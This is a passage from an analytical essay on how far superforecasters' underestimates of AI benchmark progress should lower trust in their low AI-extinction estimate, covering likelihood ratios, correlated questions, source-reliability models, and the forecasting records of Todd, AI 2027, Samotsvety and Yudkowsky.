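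A very cautious reader might refuse to guess the correlation. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proves that when someone must choose between two actions, and the better one depends on which of two things is true, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses only one source. Here that would mean relying on one AI question, with a ratio between 2.2 and 3.7. The reader would have to choose the question before seeing the results, to avoid picking one because it supported a favourite group.

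### What the approximation leaves out

The formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average, so applying it to likelihood ratios is only an approximation. Calculating the exact ratio would require the probability that each group gave to all four results together. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same gap in its later study. It doesn't know how strongly the crux questions are correlated, so it can't tell how people would update on particular combinations of answers.

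One alternative is to treat each result as a bell-curve variable crossing a threshold, with a correlation of 0.6 between the variables. The experts' forecasts then imply about a 4% chance of all four results and the superforecasters' imply 0.7%, a ratio of about 6 to 1 instead of 4.4 to 1. If the results are as strongly correlated as the forecasts allow, the chance of all four equals the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad result, and the ratio is 3.7 to 1 instead of 2.8 to 1.

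These alternatives still assume that both groups saw the questions as equally connected. The experts could instead have thought the four outcomes were unrelated, while the superforecasters thought AI would win Olympiad gold only if the other three results also happened. The experts would then have given the full set a 0.2% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of more than 11 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. There is no reason to think the groups differed this much, but the ratio can depend heavily on beliefs that can't be inferred from the separate forecasts.

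### Whether it could have been bad luck

Bad luck is not a serious explanation for the superforecasters' misses if the four questions were independent. In that case, if their probabilities were reasonable given what people knew in October 2022, all four results would happen together about once in 32,000 tries.

If the outcomes are as strongly correlated as possible, the chance rises to 2.3%, or about one in 43. The bell-curve calculation with a correlation of 0.6 gives about one in 150. A single unexpected advance in language models could have produced all four surprises, and a forecaster who gave such an advance a small chance might have been right to do so. Under the experts' forecasts, the chance is higher, at most 8.6% and about 4% in the bell-curve calculation.

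At least one person forecast AI progress much more accurately before the tournament's forecasts closed, which counts against the luck explanation. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores that any AI system would reach by the end of June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. But those forecasts covered only two benchmarks over one year, and with enough people forecasting, some will be close by chance.

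### From better on speed to better on risk

The likelihood ratio of 4.4 is about the speed of AI progress. An extinction estimate needs a second link, which is the chance that the group with the better view of AI's speed also has the better view of its risk. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 4.4 gives the experts an 82% chance of being the better judges of speed. If *s* is the strength of the second link, then:

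experts' weight on risk = 0.82 × s + 0.18 × (1 − s)

With a weak link, the group that is better on speed has a 60% chance of being better on risk. This weak link might be right if the superforecasters' low estimate comes mainly from a separate belief, such as that almost any disaster would leave survivors. The experts' weight is then 0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.4, or about 0.56. With a strong link, the chance is 90%, which would fit if a single habit of expecting little change explains both of the superforecasters' forecasts. The experts' weight is then about 0.75. Applying the two pooling rules from earlier to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, with these weights, gives the following estimates.

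| Link between speed and risk | Experts' weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50/50) | 0.50 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| Weak (60/40) | 0.56 | 1.86% | 1.22% |
| Strong (90/10) | 0.75 | 2.35% | 1.81% |
| Perfect (100/0) | 0.82 | 2.52% | 2.06% |

The missed forecasts raise the combined extinction estimate by about 10% if the link is weak, and by about 40% or 70%, depending on the rule, if the link is strong.

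The strength of the link also limits how much AI questions can raise the experts' weight on risk, however many there are. If the link is 60%, that weight cannot exceed 0.60, even if the experts beat the superforecasters on every AI question for the next decade. Treating the four questions as fully independent would raise the experts' weight only from 0.56 to just under 0.60. Arguments about the correlation between benchmarks therefore matter only to people who already think the link is fairly strong.

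### Starting from the superforecasters' general record

Even odds may be the wrong starting point, because superforecasters earned their reputation on far more than four questions. Mellers and colleagues, quoted in Aldous's *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), report that the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters stayed accurate for two years across "hundreds of questions" on many topics, even though one would expect people chosen for exceptional results to slip back towards the average.

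If every question counted equally, this record would far outweigh the AI results. Suppose superforecasters gave the actual outcome 1.1 times the probability that other forecasters did on each of 200 independent questions. The likelihood ratio would be 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million to 1, far larger than even the uncorrected 65 to 1 from the AI results.

But that ratio would compare superforecasters with ordinary forecasters, and we need to compare them with AI experts. AI experts did not answer those geopolitical questions and would have had no special knowledge of them. The tournament's own 38 questions are a closer comparison. On those, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, so even odds are a reasonable starting point, though not the only one.

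It also matters whether AI forms its own reference class, meaning a group of questions similar enough for success on one to predict success on another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that forecasting skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others. It adds that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, so treating AI separately doesn't automatically favour the experts.

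A reader can count questions outside AI but give them less weight than AI questions. Suppose that on a typical subject, superforecasters give the actual outcome 1.2 times as much probability as specialists do. On the AI questions, they gave it about 0.35 times as much. To predict how the two groups will compare on the next AI question, a reader should combine the two figures, with weights that depend on how much superforecasters' advantage varies between subjects.

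If superforecasters' advantage hardly varies between fields, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a natural-log scale, the AI results are probably a fluke and the best prediction is still 1.18. If it varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction drops to 0.58. Both figures treat the four correlated questions as equivalent to 1.43 independent ones and assume that random variation on a single question has a standard deviation of 1. Hundreds of questions about politics and economics help to establish superforecasters' average advantage, but they are little help in estimating how much that advantage changes in a technical field.

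Readers who don't start from even odds can express the four AI results as a likelihood ratio on risk itself. An experts' weight of 0.56 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, and a weight of 0.75 to about 3 to 1. Readers can then multiply their starting odds by whichever ratio fits the link they believe in.

Suppose a reader starts with 3 to 1 odds that the superforecasters are the better judges of AI risk, which is about as much confidence as Clancy had in them on biological risks. The experts' weight then rises from 0.25 to 0.30 if the link is weak, or to 0.50 if it is strong. If the reader starts at 10 to 1, the experts' weight rises from 0.09 to 0.11 or 0.23, so the superforecasters keep most of the weight even if the link is strong.

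The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while holding the others at even starting odds, a correlation of 0.6 and a link of 75%. With all three at those values, the experts' weight is 0.66. Averaging probabilities then gives a combined estimate of 2.1%, and averaging log-odds gives 1.5%.

| Assumption changed | Experts' weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
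|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between questions, from 1 to 0 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 2.0% to 2.3% | 1.4% to 1.8% |
| Link between speed and risk, from 60% to 90% | 0.56 to 0.75 | 1.9% to 2.4% | 1.2% to 1.8% |
| Starting odds on risk, from 3 to 1 for superforecasters to 3 to 1 for experts | 0.39 to 0.85 | 1.4% to 2.6% | 0.9% to 2.2% |

The starting odds matter most. The choice of pooling rule and the strength of the link come next, with similar effects. The correlation matters least, even though the table covers its full range from 0 to 1. So people who disagree about how much to discount superforecasters may agree about everything that has happened in AI since 2022 and differ only in how much they trusted superforecasters before.

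### Questions singled out after the miss was known

People are discussing these four AI questions because the results were surprising, and a critic who looks for a forecaster's worst subject will usually find something to criticize. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the resolved questions as covering six subjects, including AI benchmarks. If a well-calibrated group had a 2.3% chance of a miss this bad on each of six unrelated subjects, it would have a 13% chance of at least one such miss. With the 0.7% from the bell-curve calculation, the chance is 4%.

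Choosing the climate questions instead would have favoured the superforecasters, whose medians were closer than the experts' on both hydrogen and carbon capture. The size of the likelihood ratio depends on how widely the groups spread their forecasts. Suppose that each group's forecasts formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of 1.65 for the price of hydrogen and 4.5 for carbon capture. The ratios in the superforecasters' favour would then be about 1.9 and 2.9. With a correlation of 0.6, the combined ratio would be 2.9 to 1. Counting technology forecasts of every kind would then leave a ratio of only about 1.5 in the experts' favour.

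Still, there was some reason to single out the AI questions. The organisers had made AI a separate topic in 2022, and it is the obvious one to check when judging an estimate of AI risk. Steinhardt had also pointed out in 2023, two years before the institute published its results, that the superforecasters' benchmark forecasts looked too low. Hydrogen prices have less to do with AI risk, so there is a good case for giving them less weight. A reader who does so should treat the superforecasters' other successes and failures the same way, even when they support the reader's preferred conclusion.

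### How many questions it takes to rank forecasters

A likelihood ratio compares two particular sets of forecasts. Ranking the forecasters themselves is harder, because skill means doing better on future questions too. Aldous shows how slowly skill becomes visible in tournament scores. If *p* is the true probability of each event and *q* is the forecast, the expected total of squared errors is:

expected score = sum of p(1 − p) + sum of (q − p)²

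Part of a forecaster's expected Brier score comes from the randomness of the events, and this part is the same for everyone in the tournament. The rest depends on skill and is usually small. If an event has a true probability of 50%, a forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50%.

In simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 points 78% of the time. If the effect of luck on average scores shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the better forecaster would win a four-question contest only about 56% of the time, and would need about 450 independent questions to win 95% of the time.

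The winner of a large tournament may not be one of its most accurate forecasters. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 points, and found that the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same scores. Less accurate forecasters give more varied answers, and a few score higher because their errors happen to be in the direction of the actual outcomes. Aldous assumes that contestants' errors are independent, but in practice people who read the same news tend to make the same mistakes. The result is still a reason not to give all the weight to whichever forecaster did best on AI.

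Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations that compare a perfect forecaster with others who make random errors. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time. In a 50-question contest, the least accurate forecaster in the study beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and another with half as much error won about 24% of the time. Even if 100 questions can't separate two forecasters, the difference between them can matter for an extinction estimate, because a difference too small to notice on ordinary questions may be very large, in relative terms, for rare events.

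Real tournaments show the same uncertainty. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons that Metaculus ran between professional forecasters and AI bots in 2024 and 2025. The professionals were still ahead, by 8.9 to 20 points, but the 95% interval for each lead was roughly 20 points wide, and one interval included zero.

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, would use a small number of questions more efficiently. They estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that success on a hard question counts for more than success on an easy one. In the simplest version:

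chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On this scale, someone with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would have a 73% chance if their ability were one unit higher. With four questions, the standard error of a person's estimated ability is at least one unit. With 38 questions the minimum is about 0.32, and with 400 it is 0.1. These are best cases, because the model assumes that a person's answers are independent once their ability and the questions' difficulty are fixed. The model would also need to be adapted to forecasts, which are probabilities rather than right or wrong answers.

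Having dozens of superforecasters in the tournament doesn't make up for the lack of separate events. Averaging their forecasts removes individual mistakes, but they all faced the same four questions and the same unexpected advance in language models.

Scores are also better for comparing forecasters than for measuring how accurate any one of them is. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the difference between two contestants' scores shows their relative accuracy in the long run, but estimating one contestant's absolute error requires assumptions that are hard to check. Even if a thousand AI questions showed that the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, it might still be unclear whether the experts' forecasts were close to the true probabilities.

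*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would supply many more results, but any number of results with correlation ρ are still worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. Ten questions that depend on different things, such as robotics, company adoption and regulation, could provide more evidence than 100 benchmark scores.

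### Updating on a claim and its source together

The two-link calculation assumes that people judge the forecasters' reliability before looking at their extinction estimates. In practice, people also judge a source by what it says, and they can be right to. If a stranger insists that the earth is flat, people have good reason to trust the stranger less on other subjects.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give a formal model of this. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. Let *h* be the prior probability that a claim is true, *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. When a source reports directly on the claim, hearing it changes both beliefs:

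new trust in the source = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

new belief in the claim = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

Suppose two people each give superforecasters a 60% chance of being reliable on AI risk, and assume that an unreliable source would call the risk low half the time. The first person is 90% confident that the risk is low, and the second is 10% confident. When superforecasters report a low risk, the first person's trust in them rises to 73%, and their confidence that the risk is low rises to 97%. The second person's trust falls to 23%, although their confidence that the risk is low still rises, to 31%.

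Both people have followed the same rule correctly, yet they now disagree about the superforecasters as well as about AI. This may explain part of the dispute over the missed forecasts. People who already found the 0.38% extinction estimate implausible had a reason to distrust the superforecasters before any benchmark question resolved. They should avoid using that implausibility twice, once to lower their trust in the superforecasters and again to reject the estimate.

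Experiments suggest that people reason roughly in this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims attributed to a nurse or a drug addict, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. People trusted a source less after an unexpected claim, and were more influenced by claims from sources they trusted. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch ran a study that included sources with a shared background, and also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust.

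The model can include test questions too. Bovens and Hartmann use the example of an archaeologist who checks an uncertain dating technique on objects that have their dates carved into them. In their strict version, a reliable instrument never errs, so a single wrong date proves it unreliable. That standard is too harsh for forecasters, so suppose instead that a reliable forecaster comes close on 70% of AI questions and an unreliable one on 30%. If a reader starts 80% confident that a forecaster is reliable, four independent misses reduce that confidence to 12%. If the four misses are correlated and count as only 1.43 independent ones, confidence falls to 54%.

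Bovens and Hartmann assume that the test objects are independent, which they consider plausible if the objects differ enough, for example in site and style. The AI benchmarks are less independent, more like four pots from the same grave. The model also assumes that the instrument is equally reliable for the test objects and the object whose date is unknown. For superforecasters, that would mean being exactly as reliable about AI risk as about the speed of AI progress.

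Oddly, in the model, a second positive report from the same source can lower confidence in a theory. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and gives a positive report 80% of the time if it isn't. A researcher uses it to test two predictions of a theory, each with a 30% chance of being true if the theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the researcher starts with 50% confidence in the theory, one positive report raises it to 51.5%, but a second lowers it to 50.8%, because the instrument now looks like one that always reads positive. Superforecasters gave low extinction estimates for both AI and nuclear war. To someone who already doubted them, the two low answers together might be stronger evidence of a habit of answering "low" than of a safe world.

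However, superforecasters consistently expected too little AI progress, and a source with a steady bias can be very informative once people know about it, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees low is useful to anyone who adds two degrees. Bovens and Hartmann acknowledge that their independence assumptions need relaxing when an unreliable instrument responds to something other than what it is supposed to measure. An alternative model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, which Collins and colleagues compare with theirs, allows for many degrees of reliability, including sources that are wrong so regularly that one should believe the opposite of what they say. Superforecasters aren't that kind of source either, since they expected AI to improve and it did. Benchmark results show the direction of their bias and roughly its size, so a reader could adjust their next benchmark forecast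 upwards, but no resolved question gives a similar adjustment for extinction.

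## Who gains weight if AI track records count

If superforecasters' views on AI risk get less weight because they misjudged the speed of AI progress, other people's views get more, most obviously those of people who judged it better. But a reader who uses AI track records this way has to apply them to everyone. Forecasts of too much progress must also count as errors, and the reader can't reject the forecasters with the best records just because their risk estimates look strange.

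### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI experts and company leaders with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18.

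Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
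| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | 2026 |

Todd forecast stronger AI performance on FrontierMath than most of the panel did, but still expected the 2026 score to arrive more than three years later than it did. Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how test scores grow. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a gain of a few points on a hard test can come just before a very large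 one.

Neither mistake has much to do with whether AI will be dangerous. If superforecasters underestimated AI progress for the same reasons, readers should correct the inputs to their extinction estimates rather than treat their judgment as less reliable.

How badly a group did at forecasting AI depends partly on which questions one picks. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and the tournament's follow-up survey defined transformative AI in terms of economic growth. In a separate survey about 2025, which Epoch AI graded, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the same respondents were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

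### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all coding work and then improves to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that something expected after six months that took nine would score 0.67. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

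The scenario overestimated some measures of progress and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

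If errors in both directions count equally, the scenario's record is good. Progress ran at 75% of the pace it predicted, so it was too fast by a third. By contrast, AI came within three points of Todd's 2030 FrontierMath forecast in about a quarter of the time Todd had allowed. Judging the scenario's authors by it may also overstate their error, because it described the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

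They graded themselves, though, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. All of the graded predictions were for 2025, before AI becomes superintelligent in the scenario.

Company leaders look worse on a stricter test. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five prominent predictions settled by August 2026. Only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it is bound to include many exaggerated ones. It also marks a prediction wrong if it comes true a month late, whereas Todd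 considers how late it was. Leaders whose predicted dates are regularly six months too early would miss nearly every deadline, but they would still have a better sense of AI's speed than someone whose dates are five years too late.

One commenter on Todd's earlier article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that company leaders' statements are weak evidence because of their incentives. Promises of rapid progress help a company raise money. Leaders also see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. This helps them predict how fast AI will progress, but it is little evidence of how well they judge its dangers. If they have a good record for these reasons, it should add less weight to their views on risk than the same record would add to an outsider's.

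Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. An older Open Philanthropy analysis found that Metaculus forecasts had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other measures, such as computing power. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed milestone forecasts made by 352 AI researchers about six years before ChatGPT, and concluded that overall the researchers had got the pace "just right".

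### Risk estimates beside the records

The next table shows some of these forecasters' views on risk alongside their records. Eli Lifland's estimate comes from a 2022 post about the forecasts of Samotsvety (2022), a small forecasting team that Lifland helped start.

| Forecaster | Record on AI's speed | Risk estimate for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Much too slow | 0.38% for extinction |
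| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Too slow | 3% for extinction |
| AI experts, LEAP 2026 | Too slow on benchmarks | 5% for AI killing over 10% of people |
| Lifland | *AI 2027* about a third too fast | 35% for AI takeover |

The people who expected faster progress also saw more risk, although the last two rows are about less extreme outcomes than extinction, such as an AI takeover, which people could survive. The table has only four rows, so the pattern may also be due to who was included.

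Selection alone could produce it, since people who expect powerful AI soon may be drawn to study its dangers. Interests may matter too. Researchers who warn about AI get more attention and funding if people believe them, and forecasters known for being level-headed may be reluctant to sound alarmist. Scoring more benchmark forecasts wouldn't reveal which people these motives had influenced.

Company leaders would make an interesting fifth row in the table, but they haven't given a group estimate. They expect rapid progress and have a commercial reason to call it safe, so a high extinction estimate from them would be hard to explain by self-interest. One could argue, though, that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

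### Strong forecasters with high estimates

Samotsvety began as a three-person team on a forecasting site called CSET-Foretell, later INFER. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team came first in 2020 and in 2021, when its relative score (lower is better) was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the site's professional forecasters. It then invited other people with strong records, and some of its members are superforecasters.

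In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, 11 members of Samotsvety answered questions about AI. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question and averaged the log-odds of the rest. Because Samotsvety has many ties to effective altruism, a separate figure covers the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in the movement before joining the group.

| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
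|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |

(The figures for takeover and transformative AI assume that no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first.)

Samotsvety expected AGI much sooner than the tournament's superforecasters, who gave it a 13% chance by 2070, but its estimate of the risk is higher mainly because it considers AGI more dangerous. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and using nearly the same definition of it, the superforecasters gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100, while Samotsvety gave existential catastrophe 38%. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but it would have to be far broader to explain that difference.

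The five members with weaker ties to effective altruism thought transformative AI by 2100 slightly more likely than the full group did, but their estimate for takeover was little more than half as high. This also suggests that, even within this team, expecting powerful AI was not enough to make people expect disaster. With so few people, one or two unusual answers could account for the difference.

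Samotsvety is not a fair sample of good forecasters. Its founders looked for sensible comments as well as good scores, and added some people through social connections, so its members may agree partly because they chose each other. Most had at least read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and the team had discussed it over several weekly meetings. This gave them more preparation than many tournament participants had, but also a shared starting point. The team's scores cover all the questions it answered, so they don't show how well it forecast AI. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* pointed out that the estimate on Metaculus was only 2% to 2.5%. Lifland gives Metaculus little weight on AI, guessing that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done anything comparable to reading Carlsmith's report.

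Still, Samotsvety's existence undermines a common argument for the 0.38% estimate, which is that superforecasters have the best general record and say the risk is tiny. Some people with excellent general records think the risk is large. Estimates of takeover within Samotsvety ran from 3% to 91.5%, and a quarter of superforecasters in the tournament put extinction at 1% or more. Skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't lead people to any particular view of AI.

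Superforecasters also disagree about AI's speed. In late 2025, LEAP panelists forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 33% by the end of 2030, whereas the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. (A commenter noted that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.)

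Discounting superforecasters as a group would penalise some people whose AI forecasts were more accurate than those of most experts. Weighting individuals by their own forecasts would be fairer, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is keen to find out what its most accurate panelists believe about other topics. But individual records are noisier than group medians, so the weighting would need to be cautious.

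### The Olympiad disagreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction, now thinks it almost certainly will. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is much less pessimistic. In late 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. The one they found was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

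AI won gold in July 2025, so the likelihood ratio was about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had described this in advance as one "bit" of credit, which doubles the odds. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. The forecaster who gives an unlikely event the higher probability usually loses a little credit and occasionally gains a lot. A forecaster would need seven independent wins of this size to turn even odds into more than 100 to 1.

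Christiano at first wrote that a win should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano in a mixture of experts. A commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. Each had thought for a few hours about a field that wasn't his own, so the result mostly tested quick guesses rather than their deeper theories of AI.

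Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very abruptly, from 30% to 50%. These changes are much larger than a 5% shift in how far to trust Yudkowsky, so the medal could change beliefs about AI a good deal while hardly changing beliefs about who is a good forecaster.

Christiano has since accepted that the forecast came true. People interpreted the result itself very differently. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that prediction markets had implied that gold was unlikely that year, and argues that people needed to update their views of the future, mainly because the winning systems were general-purpose language models. It also quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's system and had himself greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 he predicted that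 AI would score 30% on the MATH test by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found the gold-medal results less impressive. Five of that year's six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, which had happened only once before since 2000, and solving five was just enough for gold. Neither company's system solved the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have gained the eighth of a bit. He had also given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and that forecast held up. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

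The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold in October 2022, when they had almost a year's more information than Yudkowsky and Christiano had. On that one question, Yudkowsky gave the correct outcome about 7 times the probability they did, and Christiano gave it 3.5 times. Anyone who uses the Olympiad result to give superforecasters less weight should, by the same logic, give more to Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, though most people would want to look at the rest of his record first.

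### Discounting a high estimate

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) examines Yudkowsky's track record. At around age 20, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build a transformative AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power making a breakthrough that would soon transform the world, whereas modern AI has needed vast computing power and data. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as much more rigorous than they were.

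Garfinkel concludes that readers shouldn't give Yudkowsky's risk estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single digits. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples.

The researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. People who never make bold claims have no embarrassing predictions, so an exercise like this rewards caution. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would rather correct for that and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. He thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that doubling or halving a probability seldom changes a decision.

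Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, disagreed, arguing that the probability affects decisions. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of worlds if the chance is below 50%. Garfinkel likewise separated whether Yudkowsky is an original thinker from whether to trust his probabilities. In a later comment on the post, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he found the examples. But he still held that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

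Ngo proposes correcting a forecaster and then trusting the result, which resembles an input correction. Readers could treat superforecasters the same way, but the two sides' estimates would remain far apart. Correcting the superforecasters' timelines raises their extinction estimate from 0.38% to about 1.7% at most, using their own conditional forecasts, while halving Yudkowsky's near-certainty still leaves almost 50%.

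If predicting too much change is a reason to discount a very high risk estimate, as Garfinkel argues, then predicting too little should be a reason to discount a very low one. The superforecasters' 0.38% is also a confident estimate, as far from even odds as 99.62% would be.

There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they don't all favour the same side. The case against Yudkowsky is stronger in that his nanotechnology forecast also predicted extinction from a new technology, so it is much closer to his present claim than a MATH score is to the superforecasters' claim about extinction. But Garfinkel chose his examples after the fact, and some are more than 20 years old, whereas the superforecasters gave probabilities in 2022 on questions the organisers had fixed in advance, which strengthens the case against the superforecasters.

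The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a prediction of extinction needs unusually strong support. That may be right, but it applies regardless of anyone's track record, so it doesn't justify counting bad forecasts against only one side.

The same thing happens in the other direction. A commenter who thought the risk estimate in Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* was too low complained that effective altruists have a "track record of low-balling" such probabilities. But no estimate of extinction from AI has reached its end date, so the record can only show that people used to give lower numbers than they, or the commenter, did later.

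A reader can give Garfinkel's argument and its mirror image different weights, but can't reasonably accept one and dismiss the other. Someone who accepts both will trust the 0.38% and the near-certainty less, and will move towards estimates in between, such as the tournament experts' 3% or Samotsvety's 25%. The track records give little reason to prefer either of those, because the experts underestimated AI progress too and nobody has scored Samotsvety on the same questions.
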